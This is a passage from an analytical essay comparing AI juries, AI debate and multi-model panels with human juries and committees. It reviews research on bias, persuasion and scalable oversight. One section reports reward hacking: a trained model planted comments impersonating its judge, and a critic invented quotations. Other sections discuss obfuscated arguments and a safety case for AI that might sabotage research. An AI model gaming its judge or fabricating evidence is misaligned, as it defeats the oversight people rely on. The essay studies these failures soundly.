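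Other research is more favorable to the devil's advocate. Charles Schwenk's 1990 meta-analysis found that groups and individuals made better decisions with a devil's advocate than when they relied on an expert's unchallenged recommendation. Stefan Schulz-Hardt, Marc Jochims and Dieter Frey (2002) found that sincere disagreement did more than a devil's advocate to stop groups from looking only for evidence on their own side. Together, these results suggest that an assigned critic is usually better than none, but that a sincere dissenter is more effective.

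Sincere disagreement doesn't always help. In Stasser and Titus's caucus experiment, groups that started out divided between two wrong candidates did no better than groups that mostly agreed. Nemeth measured the number and quality of people's ideas, not whether a jury reaches the right verdict.

### Three models acquit a teenager

UNC School of Law's *AI Jury Finds Teen Not Guilty in Mock Trial* (2025) describes a mock trial on 24 October 2025, in which law students at the University of North Carolina tried a fictional robbery case before a jury of ChatGPT, Claude and Grok. The defendant, Henry Justus, was a Black 17-year-old who had stood behind a smaller white student while someone else demanded the student's money. The jury had to decide whether Justus had meant to help with the robbery. Software transcribed the live testimony and sent the text to the models.

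ChatGPT's initial answer leaned towards guilty, Claude's supported acquittal and Grok's was undecided. After several rounds of discussion, all three voted to acquit because the evidence didn't prove that Justus shared the robber's intent.

Joseph Kennedy, the law professor who designed the mock trial, had defended a teenager in the real case behind it. The judge in that case, sitting without a jury, convicted quickly, and an appeals court upheld the conviction. The models acquitted, but the difference doesn't show who was right. A human jury might also have acquitted in the real case. The mock trial used student actors and invented details, and the models heard the case only once.

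People use "AI jurors" to study whether models can predict what human jurors will do and whether models judge well. A lawyer preparing for trial wants to know the first, while a court thinking of replacing jurors would need to know the second. A model can predict well and still judge badly, because if a jury is prejudiced, an accurate prediction of its verdict will be prejudiced too.

### Predicting human jurors

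In *Michael Scott Is Not a Juror*, Harrington and Stillwell (2026) directly tested whether language models can predict jurors' reactions. They asked about 1,200 American adults to read a robbery case in which an accomplice's confession implicated the defendant. Each participant read one of four versions, including one that named the defendant and one that called him only "the other person". They then rated from 0 to 10 how much more likely it made them to find the defendant guilty. American courts often have to guess how a "reasonable juror" would react to such wording, so a model that could predict the reaction would be useful.

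The researchers first let models invent their own jurors, including Michael Scott, the manager in the television comedy *The Office*, and a 102-year-old marine biologist who also worked as a DJ. For the main test, they gave each model the sex, ethnicity, politics, income and education of a real participant and asked it to answer as that person.

| | Average error | Average error, counting direction |
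|---|---|---|
| Always guessing the human average | 2.03 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 2.52 | −0.04 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 2.93 | +0.81 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.36 | −2.34 |

Harrington and Stillwell describe the first row as the natural variation among people. It also means that ignoring the profiles and always guessing the average rating would have beaten every model, although knowing that average requires the human results. GPT-4.1's errors nearly cancelled out, so it could be useful for estimating how people in general would react. Claude rated the confessions much less incriminating than people did, which could badly mislead a lawyer.

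Training on people's actual answers appears to help. Harrington and Stillwell report significant gains in accuracy after fine-tuning an open-source model on their data. Simpler software can also do well with the right data. In *Predicting Juror Predisposition Using Machine Learning*, Murthy and Carlson (2026) used mock jurors' questionnaires and verdicts in an unfair dismissal case. Two standard statistical methods predicted the jurors' leanings significantly better than professional jury consultants did with the same information.

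*When Does Defendant Statement Matter?* (Wu, 2026) is the broadest test and uses newer models. GPT-5.4 wrote 500 disputed criminal cases and profiles of twelve jurors, each with a political score from −5 (most conservative) to +5 (most liberal). Twenty models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, then gave each juror's verdict with and without a statement from the defendant. A practising lawyer checked the cases.

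With most models, the statement left the verdict unchanged about 70% to 80% of the time. With 15 of the 20 models, it made verdicts slightly harsher on average, sometimes because a simulated juror took an expression of remorse as an admission. Conservative simulated jurors were harsher than liberal ones, and jurors were more lenient towards defendants whose backgrounds matched their own politics.

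Wu notes that psychologists have found similar patterns in people. But a model can produce them by following a stereotype about how conservatives or liberals behave, and the size of the effect may be wrong even if its direction is right. Harrington and Stillwell's comparison with the ratings of matched individuals is a harder test, and the models they used did poorly. The newer models Wu used may do better, but his results don't establish that.

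### Judging well

It is harder to test whether a model judges well, because most verdicts can't be checked against a known right answer, though DNA evidence occasionally proves that a jury convicted the wrong person. Researchers can still test whether a model applies the standard of proof, treats similar cases alike and ignores facts that shouldn't matter.

In *LLMs as Jurors*, Sun, Zappalà and colleagues (2025) repeated an experiment that Fraser and colleagues had run on people in 2023. The experiment used 24 versions of a sexual assault trial transcript. The defendant was either Black or white and either a landscaper or a dentist, one or five people had accused him, and the alleged victim had waited 5, 20 or 35 years to report the assault. GPT-4o, o1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each read the transcripts 768 times, estimated the probability of guilt and gave a verdict.

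The models put the probability of guilt at about 64% on average, compared with 59% for people. But they voted to convict only 21% of the time, while people did so 49% of the time. Part of the difference arises because people's estimates varied much more, so more of them were very high. If the estimates roughly followed a bell curve, people convicted when they thought guilt was at least about 60% likely, and the models at about 74%. Courts don't define reasonable doubt as a number, but 60% is surely too low, so in this respect the models came closer to applying the law.

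In the North Carolina trial, some models called themselves undecided while reporting a confidence of about 0.55. The philosopher Matthew Kotzen pointed out that a juror who is 55% sure of guilt isn't undecided and should acquit.

The models' estimates were also much more consistent than people's, with standard deviations of 2.7 to 11.8 points compared with 22 to 32. The regression results imply that Claude voted guilty only about four times in 768. Consistency helps treat defendants equally, since the verdict depends less on who is on the jury. But a jury of twelve copies of Claude would contain almost no disagreement, and any mistake in how it judged a case would be repeated in every courtroom.

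Facts that should be irrelevant still affected the verdicts. The odds of conviction were 1.58 times as high for white defendants as for Black ones, and 1.25 times as high for the dentist as for the landscaper. People in the original experiment were also harsher on white defendants. The odds were 18 times as high with five accusers as with one. More accusers may be evidence of guilt, but many legal systems restrict such evidence because juries can give it too much weight.

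The apparent bias depended on the method of testing. When o1 compared two versions of the case side by side, it rated the low-status defendant as more likely to be guilty, the opposite of the overall result from separate readings. Sun and colleagues also cite an experiment by Hofmann and colleagues (2024) in which models convicted speakers of African American English more often, without any mention of race. A court that checked a model only by changing "Black" to "white" could conclude that the model favoured Black defendants and miss the effect of how a defendant speaks.

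### Twelve angry models

None of those experiments included a discussion. *12 Angry AI Agents* (Ersoz, 2026) includes one, based on the jury in the 1957 film *12 Angry Men*, in which one juror gradually persuades the other eleven to acquit a teenager of murder. (Ellsworth had to discard one of her mock juries because a member who had recently acted in *12 Angry Men* dominated the discussion with arguments from the script.) Ersoz gave twelve copies of a model the characters' personalities, prejudices and main arguments, then let them argue.

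He ran each model three times in each of three conditions. In the first, the jurors started with their votes from the film. In the second, they chose their own first votes. In the third, they started with the votes from the film but were told to be open-minded. The table shows how many votes changed per run.

| | Votes from the film | Own first vote | Told to be open-minded |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1.0 | 0.7 | 1.0 |
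| Llama-4-Scout | 2.0 | 3.3 | 6.0 |

Seventeen of the 18 juries hung. The other, a Llama jury that chose its own first votes, acquitted. Llama jurors sometimes announced a unanimous verdict when there was none, and wrote "THE END".

Ersoz compares the models with the film, which is an odd standard because real jurors seldom do what its hero does either. The initial majority nearly always wins. The simulated dissenter changed almost no minds, but it is more surprising that the other eleven jurors couldn't persuade the dissenter. The simulated juries hung 94% of the time, compared with about 6% for real juries.

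The instructions may largely explain why models did not change their positions. Ersoz told one juror to be absolutely certain of the boy's guilt and another to be unshakeable in his commitment to justice, so a model that held its position was following its instructions. A run also ended after three consecutive votes without a change, which could happen when each juror had spoken only about three times. In the North Carolina trial, models that were not given such characters changed their positions and agreed.

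Ersoz suggests that GPT-4o was more rigid because of heavier training on human feedback, in which people's ratings of a model's answers shape its behaviour. But the two models differ in many other ways, and OpenAI hasn't published the details of GPT-4o's training. The study had three runs per condition and no human comparison, so it is better evidence about role-playing than about whether models can deliberate. Its results are still a reason for caution about assigning characters to create disagreement, because a character who can't be persuaded contributes a fixed vote.

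### What an accurate verdict leaves out

Even a model that got every fact right would not do everything a jury does. Many verdicts also depend on community standards, which jurors use to judge whether a driver took reasonable care or a frightened person reacted reasonably. Several disagreements in the Arizona recordings were about what counted as proper behaviour. Eisha Jain, a law professor who commented on the North Carolina trial, said that real jurors draw on memories of how they made decisions at 15. The models discussed the elements of the offence instead.

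A language model's training data includes many descriptions of being 15, and the model could bring them up if asked. But it can't be one of the defendant's neighbours or have to live with the verdict. A company also chooses how to train the model, whereas a court draws jurors from the public and gives both sides some say in who serves.

Juries can also acquit a defendant whom the evidence proves guilty, because they think the law is unjust or the prosecution should never have happened. This is called jury nullification. Jain doubted that models would see nullification as an option, or would ask why a case was a criminal matter. Nobody has tested this. A developer could presumably instruct a model to consider nullification, but the power would then depend on the developer. Jurors can use it against the government because they answer to nobody for an acquittal and serve only until the trial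 ends. If a model acquitted too many people whom the government wanted to convict, officials could demand a different model.

Juries have used this freedom well and badly. Abramson's *We, the Jury* (1994) credits jurors with the courage to protect dissenters such as John Peter Zenger, the colonial printer whom a New York jury acquitted of libelling the governor in 1735. It also mentions Emmett Till, a Black 14-year-old whom white men murdered in Mississippi in 1955. An all-white jury acquitted two of the men, who later admitted the killing to a magazine. A model that stuck to the evidence might have convicted Till's killers, but it might also have convicted Zenger.

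The people affected must also accept the verdict. In a survey that Diamond and colleagues cite, members of the public considered unanimous criminal verdicts fairer and more accurate than majority ones. Unanimity among twelve strangers who began with different views is a persuasive sign that the evidence was strong. Twelve copies of a model would agree far more easily, so their unanimity should persuade people less. As in the experiment on AI judges, people may also find the procedure less fair because no person decided.

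Kennedy wondered whether people would come to trust models' verdicts after ten years of taking medical and financial advice from them. He still thinks models shouldn't serve as jurors in criminal cases, because people want other people to judge them when their liberty is at stake.

### The reply that jurors are biased

Defenders of AI jurors can argue that the "life experience" human jurors bring often includes prejudice. Andy Hessick, the law school's interim dean, introduced the North Carolina trial by saying that jurors have biases, take mental shortcuts and stop paying attention. Sommers and Ellsworth, in *How Much Do We Really Know About Race and Juries?*, list several famous trials after which people blamed the verdict on race. Jurors who decide whether a teenager looked "menacing" may be drawing on experience, racial stereotypes or both, and they may not know which.

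A model has an advantage over a jury because researchers can test it for bias by running the same case hundreds of times with one detail changed. Nobody can do that with a jury, and a juror who sincerely denies being prejudiced may be wrong. If the test reveals a bias, developers can try to reduce it and test again.

However, language models have not been shown to be neutral. Those that Sun and colleagues tested had biases too, and some of these depended on how the researchers asked. Jurors also have different prejudices, which may partly offset one another, and they can challenge each other's prejudiced remarks. Sommers's results suggest that serving on a racially mixed jury makes white jurors more careful, so changing who serves can reduce errors without replacing jurors with models.

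Most American defendants never get a jury because they plead guilty in exchange for a lighter sentence. Kennedy argued that, for them, an AI trial should be compared with no trial. A quick hearing before a model might expose a weak prosecution case that a frightened defendant would otherwise not contest. The result could be advisory, leaving the defendant free to demand a human jury. But if prosecutors offered worse plea deals to everyone the model found guilty, fewer defendants might dare to ask for one.

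## AI debate as a substitute for argument among reviewers

In AI debate, two AI systems argue a question in front of a person, much as two lawyers argue a case before the jurors discuss it. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed it at OpenAI in *AI safety via debate* (2018) as a way for people to supervise systems more capable than themselves. A committee has a similar problem when it receives a model's recommendation in a field few of its members know well.

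### The rules of the game

Two AI systems see a question and state their answers. They then take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit, and a judge picks the winner. The judge's instruction might be "The winner is the agent who said the most useful true thing." In training, the system plays against copies of itself, and each side gains only what the other loses.

AI debate rests on the claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. If this is true, a system trained to win will learn to be honest, because its opponent would expose its lies. Irving and colleagues say that only experiments can establish whether the claim holds in a particular setting.

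They also explain why an opponent should help in theory. Suppose the judge can only do a quick check, $H$, on a question $q$. Without an opponent, Alice wins if she can find any statement $x$ that passes the check. With an opponent, she needs a statement that survives every reply $y$ Bob could make:

$$\exists x\, \forall y:\ H(q, x, y) = 1.$$

More rounds of debate let the same judge settle harder questions. If both sides play perfectly, a judge limited to quick checks can settle any problem in a very large class called PSPACE, which includes finding the best move in a game of Go with a limit on turns. Irving and colleagues call this an analogy because real systems don't play perfectly and human judges make mistakes.

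Debate was proposed mainly as a way to train AI systems, which could then answer questions without an opponent. A review committee would more likely hold a debate about each case, and most experiments have tested debate in that form.

### Exposing a false step

Suppose Alice claims that there are 26 prime numbers below 100. There are 25, but the judge doesn't want to check them all. Under a method that Irving and colleagues describe, Alice must say how many of her 26 fall in each half of the range. Bob says which half is wrong, and Alice splits that half the same way.

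| Alice's claim | How she splits it | Bob disputes |
|---|---|---|
| 26 primes from 1 to 99 | 15 up to 49, 11 from 50 | 50 to 99 |
| 11 from 50 to 99 | 6 up to 74, 5 from 75 | 75 to 99 |
| 5 from 75 to 99 | 2 up to 87, 3 from 88 | 88 to 99 |
| 3 from 88 to 99 | 2 up to 93, 1 from 94 | 88 to 93 |
| 2 from 88 to 93 | 1 up to 90, 1 from 91 | 91 to 93 |
| 1 from 91 to 93 | 91 itself, none after it | 91 |

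Alice now has to claim that 91 is prime. Bob replies that 7 × 13 = 91, and the judge only has to check one multiplication. Alice could have hidden the extra prime elsewhere, but her counts for the two halves must add up to her total, so if the total is false, at least one of those counts is false too. For a range of a billion numbers, about 30 rounds would be enough.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives a more practical example, in which one system writes a large piece of software and another reviews it. The reviewer disputes a single step that depends on a software library. The first system cites the library's documentation, and the reviewer answers that the program runs on a different version of the library. The judge can look up the version without understanding the rest of the code.

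Debate would suit some tumour board cases. In one Hamburg case, GPT-4 recommended removing a tumour. An opposing debater could have quoted the scan report's warning about poor image quality, and a judge who was not a surgeon could have seen the problem.

### Tests with a hidden text

To test debate, researchers need questions that the debaters can answer and the judge can't. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) used questions about science fiction stories that only the debaters could read. Each debater defended one of two answers and could reveal short quotations, which the software certified as genuine. Because the stories were fictional, judges couldn't rely on what they already knew. Many of the human debaters belonged to New York University's debating team.

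The researchers compared debate with consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for one answer and the judge asks questions. They assigned the adviser the wrong answer half the time. Consultancy resembles ordinary chatbot use, since a user typically reviews one model's answer (*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, 2026). According to *Confirmation bias* (2025), the set-up can also induce automation bias.

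In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) used the same kind of task with language models as debaters. At each turn, GPT-4-Turbo wrote 16 versions of its argument, and a second step selected the most persuasive. The table shows how often judges chose the right answer.

| | Debaters and advisers | Judges | No help | Consultancy | Debate |
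|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues | People | People | Not tested | 74% | 84% |
| Michael and colleagues | GPT-4 | People | Not tested | 80% | 78% |
| Khan and colleagues | GPT-4-Turbo | People | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| Khan and colleagues | GPT-4-Turbo | Language models | 48% | 54% | 76% |

When the advisers were human, 52% of the judges' mistakes involved failing to get key evidence from an adviser defending the wrong answer. A debater can't easily hide evidence this way, because the opponent has read the same story. As an adviser in 2023, GPT-4 was bad at defending wrong answers. Judges were right 87% of the time when it defended the wrong answer, compared with 74% when it defended the right one, so an opponent had little to add.

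An opponent becomes more useful to judges as models get better at arguing for false answers. When Khan and colleagues made models more persuasive, judges became more accurate in debates and less accurate in consultancies, where a single model argues without an opponent.

Consultancy is a weak baseline, though, because few organisations would use an adviser that is wrong half the time. Human advisers in the 2023 experiment fooled judges 40% of the time when defending the wrong answer. If the cases were split evenly, the overall accuracy of 74% implies that judges were right about 88% of the time when the adviser was right. With an adviser who was right 90% of the time, judges would then reach about 85%, slightly above the 84% for debate, and a judge who always accepted the advice would reach 90%. Debate helps when the adviser is wrong, raising accuracy from 60% to 84%, and a committee that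 fears rare but serious errors might care most about those cases.

Another difficulty is that the judge could not read the text, whereas a committee can usually read the file itself. Khan and colleagues acknowledge that without certified quotations, a dishonest debater could invent a different story and the judge would have no way to tell. The debaters also picked out relevant passages, so some of the benefit may have come from that rather than from the argument.

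### Tests with nothing hidden

*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) tested language models on nine tasks, including mathematics, science and logic. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro argued, and four models of varying strength judged. Debate beat consultancy in every type of task. In tasks where an article was normally hidden from the judges, however, they did best when they were allowed to read it.

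When nothing was hidden from the judges, debate gave them little or no advantage over answering alone. GPT-3.5 improved, and Gemini 1.0 Pro's performance didn't change significantly. The weakest judge did worse with a debate than without one, as did Gemini 1.5 Pro when it judged debates between copies of itself.

Kenton and colleagues also looked at the cases where the adviser argued for the answer it would have chosen. Judges believed the adviser about equally often whether it was right or wrong. When the adviser had an opponent, judges caught many more of the wrong answers but also rejected more of the right ones.

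In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) found conditions under which debate works with nothing hidden. One model proposed a solution to a programming problem or visual logic puzzle, and a critic could agree or disagree. A weaker model then judged whether the solution was correct.

Adding the critic raised the judge's macro-F1 score by 7 to 16 percentage points in three of five pairings and made no difference in the other two. Macro-F1 gives equal weight to performance on correct and incorrect solutions. Most of the improvement came from rejecting incorrect solutions. The critic helped when it was better than the judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones, and when the judge checked the criticism instead of just summarising it. Elasky and colleagues caution that five pairings are too few to establish a rule.

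A single critique provided nearly all of the benefit, and letting the two sides answer each other added nothing measurable. A committee could therefore use a much shorter procedure, in which one model drafts a recommendation and another criticises it once before a person decides.

### Judges with opinions of their own

Nobody had a prior opinion about the science fiction stories, but committee members often have opinions about their cases. For *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), Rahman, Issaka and colleagues recruited 68 people, half with mainstream views about COVID-19 and half sceptics. Each judged claims about the disease before and after hearing from GPT-4o.

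Debate raised judges' accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%. With a single adviser, accuracy fell from 61.4% to 60.0%. The adviser did the most damage when it argued against a judge who had started with the right answer. In those 140 sessions, the judge ended with the right answer only 49.3% of the time.

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) used a newer debater, Claude Opus 4.5, and less familiar scientific topics. About half of their judges started with a false belief about the general topic. Debate raised the judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, a statistically significant gain, while accuracy with a single adviser went from 51.3% to 48.8%.

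These results support debate less strongly than the title suggests. The debate group began below the 50% expected from guessing and finished only a little above it, at 57.6%. The percentages imply 92 judges, too few to show that the final score is better than guessing. The difference between the two groups' final scores could also easily be due to chance.

Other participants read a debate and then discussed it in small groups. They were right 63.0% of the time before the discussion and 62.2% afterwards. A majority vote of separate judgements was right 62.5% of the time, and giving more weight to confident judges raised this to 65.3%. Everyone in a group had read the same transcript, so they had few new facts to share.

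Language models were less consistent judges. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that drop was not quite statistically significant. Carro and colleagues also had seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4 discuss each debate. Copies in the minority abandoned a correct answer 16.5% of the time and a wrong one 8.6% of the time. When the group mixed different models, those in the minority abandoned a correct answer 11.1% of the time and a wrong one 27.8%.

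### Training a model to win

All these experiments told models to argue but did not train them to win. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) did train models to win, using mathematics problems and rewarding them based on a weaker model's verdicts on their answers. A model trained this way can learn to exploit the judge's mistakes instead of solving the problems, which is called reward hacking.

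Without an opponent, the model inserted comments that impersonated the judge or a critic. By 60% of the way through training, nearly all of its answers contained them. Its rewards kept rising while its accuracy fell.

The researchers then added a critic that earned rewards by persuading the judge that the answer was wrong. The judge stayed reliable for much longer, and accuracy held up. At its best, the model trained with a critic solved 74.7% of new problems, compared with 72.6% without one and 77.3% when trained using the correct answers.

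But the critic learned to exploit the judge too. In early trials it won nearly every case by writing at great length, so the researchers limited its critiques to 150 words. When they weakened the judge, the critic invented quotations. One version of its instructions told it to confirm correct solutions. It often did so early in training but rarely by the end, because it was rewarded only for winning.

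### Errors that nobody can find

Bob could expose Alice's false prime because he knew where it was. In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano reported that in their tests with human debaters, a dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate. They called this the obfuscated arguments problem and had no solution.

A computer can quickly show that a very large number isn't prime without finding its factors. Suppose Alice claims in a debate that such a number is prime. She divides the possible factors into a million ranges and says of each, "There is no factor here." Her opponent, Bob, knows that at least one of these statements is false, but to find it he would have to factor the number, which may be practically impossible. Alice doesn't know where the error is either. If the judge asks Bob to point to it, he can only guess, and the judge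 can't tell him from a dishonest critic objecting to a sound argument.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues propose prover-estimator debate, in which Alice, the prover, still breaks her claim into smaller ones, but Bob, the estimator, only has to say how probable each one is. Alice then picks a probability that she thinks is wrong and says whether it is too high or too low. The debate continues on that smaller claim. If Alice can't find a probability that is substantially wrong, Bob wins.

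In the example, Bob could give each range a one-in-a-million chance of containing a factor. Alice can't show that he is badly wrong about any of them, because she doesn't know where the factor is. But over a million ranges, these chances add up to one expected error, which is enough to defeat her argument.

This protection makes the procedure reject some true claims. If the number were prime, an honest Alice who used the same million-part argument would also lose. She needs a stable argument to win, meaning one whose conclusion doesn't change when the probabilities of its parts change slightly. A quick mathematical test of whether the number is prime might provide one. A recommendation would fail if it depended on twenty uncertain judgements all being right, but could succeed if several separate findings supported it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues show that an honest Bob can still defeat false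 claims on average when no stable argument exists.

Their proof also assumes that the judge answers the simple questions at the end correctly and that training produces debaters that play the game nearly as well as they can. Bob may also need somewhat more computing power than Alice. Three of the authors found and corrected an error in the definition of stability in the first version of the main theorem. The proof gives no evidence that real models would behave this way after training.

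### What a safety case would require

A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Buhl and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, outline one for an AI system that does research inside an AI company and could sabotage it. Four things must hold:

- Training has made the system good at debate.
- A system that is good at debate is mostly honest.
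- It stays honest while people are using it.
- The setting can tolerate some errors.

Most of the difficulties are in the first two. Training must explore enough strategies to find the best ones and settle instead of cycling between them. The judge must be accurate enough to reward honesty, and obfuscated arguments must not win. Buhl and colleagues conclude that the overall argument "is not strong with current techniques".

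The fourth condition would differ between committees, and even between decisions by the same committee. For example, an ethics board can tolerate a system that sometimes asks for an unnecessary document, but not one that sometimes approves a dangerous trial.

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticises this kind of safety case for departing from practice in established safety-critical industries, where a safety case covers how to limit harm throughout a system's life. A hospital would therefore also have to say who would notice that a debate had produced a bad recommendation, and how they could stop the treatment.

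### Debate compared with a committee

None of these experiments compared debate with a working committee, so any comparison has to combine separate pieces of evidence.

The clearest advantage of AI debate is that one debater always argues the other side. Ethics boards often failed to mention how a study's risks compared with its benefits. A critic assigned to oppose approval would probably raise the subject, and wouldn't stay silent to avoid embarrassing a senior colleague.

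This is assigned dissent, which in Nemeth's experiments stimulated less thought than sincere dissent. It is also less informative. When a colleague who usually agrees objects to a study, the objection itself is a reason to look again. If a critic objects to everything, as the one in Kenton and colleagues' training nearly did, the judge learns nothing from the fact that it objected and has to examine each point. A critic that may agree, like Elasky and colleagues', gives the judge more information, as would Irving and colleagues' original game, in which both sides may give the same answer.

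Debate should be good at exposing a flaw in a stated argument. When some of Ellsworth's mock jurors confused self-defence with involuntary manslaughter, an opponent with access to the judge's instructions could have quoted the relevant passage.

AI debaters can't supply a fact that neither has. One could argue that the 87-year-old with throat cancer was too frail for radiotherapy and the other that he wasn't, but neither would have met him. At best, one would point out that the file doesn't mention his fitness, and the judge could ask the surgeon. If the file is wrong, as it was when a Hamburg referral said a cancer had spread, both debaters may accept the error and argue about something else.

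AI debaters may also share blind spots. In most of these experiments, the same model argued both sides. If it doesn't know that two drugs interact badly, neither side will mention the interaction. Using different models should help, to the extent that they make different mistakes.

A debate with one judge also produces only one verdict, so it doesn't cancel individual errors as a vote does. An organisation could have several people read the same transcript and vote, which worked fairly well for Carro and colleagues. But if the transcript is misleading, they may all make the same mistake.

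When the disagreement is about values, the patient could be the judge. One model could argue for surgery and another for chemoradiotherapy, and the man with tonsil cancer could question them for as long as he liked. But he would be frightened and have no medical training, and both models would be very persuasive.

### Persuading the judge

In June 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues reported in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* that AI was more persuasive than debating champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money. An AI debater this persuasive might convince a judge of a false answer.

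The usual reply is that a debate has a skilled speaker on each side, so the judge doesn't need to resist persuasion as long as the truth is easier to argue for. Khan and colleagues found that the advantage of defending the right answer grew as models became more persuasive. Kenton and colleagues tested a wider range of tasks in 2024 and found that defending the right answer still helped, but the advantage didn't clearly grow with persuasiveness.

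*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) gives a reason to doubt that AI debate favors the truth. In its experiments, arguing for the truth gave language models a smaller advantage than it gave people, and the researchers suggest that this advantage may shrink further as models become more persuasive. When listeners were initially unsure of the answer, models persuaded them equally well of true and false claims. The models had no opponent in these conversations, whereas Khan and colleagues' debates had both opponents and certified quotations, which may be why the truth did so well in them.

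Defenders can also point out that human committees are easy to sway. Nobody on the tumour board was assigned to question the surgeon's "very good 87", and forceful speakers tended to get their way in Ellsworth's juries. Debate at least guarantees a reply, though the judge has to pay attention to it. When judges reached the wrong verdict in Michael and colleagues' human debates, they had missed a clear argument from the honest side in 38% of cases and stopped the debate after one round in 25%.

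A committee could also accept only confident verdicts and discuss the remaining cases itself. In Khan and colleagues' experiment, human judges were at least 75% confident on 65% of the questions, and they were right on 94% of those. Results like these would save a committee a lot of work. In Carro and colleagues' experiment, which had no certified quotations, even the judges who were at least 85% confident were right only 75% of the time, and only 28% of judges were that confident. A hospital would need to find out which experiment its own cases resembled before it let a confident judge replace the meeting.

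## Panels of several AI models

Unlike a debate, which needs a judge, a panel of models settles the answer itself, by voting or discussion. This is closer to what a committee does. It also takes little human effort to run on thousands of cases, because nobody has to read a transcript. By Condorcet's reasoning, though, a panel can cancel out its members' mistakes only if the members tend to make different ones.

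### Separate votes

In the simplest kind of panel, each model grades without seeing the others' marks. Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues (2024), in *Replacing Judges with Juries*, asked three small models from different developers to grade other models' answers to factual questions this way. Each grader compared the answer with a reference answer and marked it correct or incorrect, and the majority mark was final. The table shows how well the marks matched those of human graders, on a scale where 0 is agreement by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

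| | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 alone | 0.63 | 0.84 | 0.83 |
| Best member of the panel alone | 0.75 | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Panel of three | 0.76 | 0.91 | 0.87 |

The panel beat GPT-4, a much larger model, at less than a seventh of the price. GPT-4's low score on the first set was partly due to its instructions, since telling it not to overthink raised the score to 0.73. The panel was hardly any better than its best member, which was Anthropic's Haiku on two sets and Cohere's Command R on the third. Its main benefit was that nobody had to know in advance which model to pick.

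Medical researchers already use panels like this. *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026) required more than 10,000 gradings of models' diagnoses, too many for human experts. Models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic graded the diagnoses separately, and the researchers averaged their scores. They compared these averages with 300 scores from human panels and found that the AI panel was consistently stricter.

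### Rounds of discussion among copies

*Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2023) describes a debate between copies of one model, none of which is assigned a side. Each copy first answers alone. The software then adds the other copies' answers to each copy's prompt and asks for an updated answer, and it can repeat this for several rounds.

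In one example, a treasure chest holds 175 diamonds, 35 fewer rubies than diamonds, and twice as many emeralds as rubies. One copy correctly calculated a total of 595 gems. The other went wrong in its algebra and gave 225. After reading the correct solution, it corrected the number of rubies but made a new mistake with the emeralds and gave 560. In the next round, it also gave 595.

Du and colleagues mostly used three copies of ChatGPT and two rounds of discussion. On arithmetic problems, a single copy was right 67.0% of the time, a majority vote 69.0% and a discussion 81.8%. On school mathematics the figures were 77%, 81% and 85%, and the difference between voting and discussion is within the margin of error. In some cases every copy started with a wrong answer and the group still finished with the right one, which can't happen in a vote because it only chooses among the copies' initial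 answers.

### One model playing five doctors

*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) describes a panel that Microsoft built out of a single model and tested on 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The panel starts each case with two or three sentences about the patient and must ask questions, order tests and decide when to diagnose. Another model holds the full case file and releases only what the panel asks for. If the file has no result for a test, this second model makes up a plausible one.

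The system, called MAI-DxO, has one model play five doctors. The first keeps a ranked list of possible diagnoses, the second chooses tests, the third argues against the leading diagnosis, the fourth objects to wasteful tests, and the fifth checks the others' work for consistency. After conferring, they ask a question, order tests or commit to a diagnosis. In the results below, OpenAI's o3 plays the doctors.

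| | Correct diagnoses | Cost of visits and tests per case |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 19.9% | $2,963 |
| o3 alone | 78.6% | $7,850 |
| o3 playing five doctors | 81.9% | $4,735 |
| Several such panels, plus one to choose the final answer | 85.5% | $7,184 |

The five roles made o3 much cheaper, but the rise from 78.6% to 81.9% was not statistically significant. Running several panels did produce a significant gain. Weaker models benefited more from the roles, which suggests that the roles matter less as models improve.

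One patient, in hospital for alcohol withdrawal, had swallowed hand sanitiser. Working alone, o3 fixated on antibiotic poisoning, ordered a brain scan and reached the wrong diagnosis at a cost of $3,431. The panel, as a good colleague would, considered what a patient might be exposed to in a hospital and asked about hand sanitiser. It reached the right diagnosis for $795. However, o3 alone had a bare prompt that did not tell it to consider the cost of tests or look for contrary evidence. Better instructions to a single model might have achieved some of the same savings.

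Removing the specialists from a similar system is a more direct test of what they add. *MeDxAgent* (2026) reports that accuracy fell from 57.4% to 55.7% without them, and to 54.4% without the component that summarised the case.

The comparison with doctors is much less informative than the gap between 20% and 82% suggests. All 21 doctors were generalists working alone, and they weren't allowed to use search engines or other outside help. The journal publishes these cases because they are hard, and in practice a generalist would refer many of them to a specialist. Nori and colleagues acknowledge this and ask whether a hospital team would be a fairer comparison. The set also included no healthy patients, so they couldn't measure how often the system finds a disease that isn't there. The experiment is good evidence that o3 can draw on more medicine than one generalist can remember, but it didn't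 test the system against a committee.

### Whether discussion adds anything to a vote

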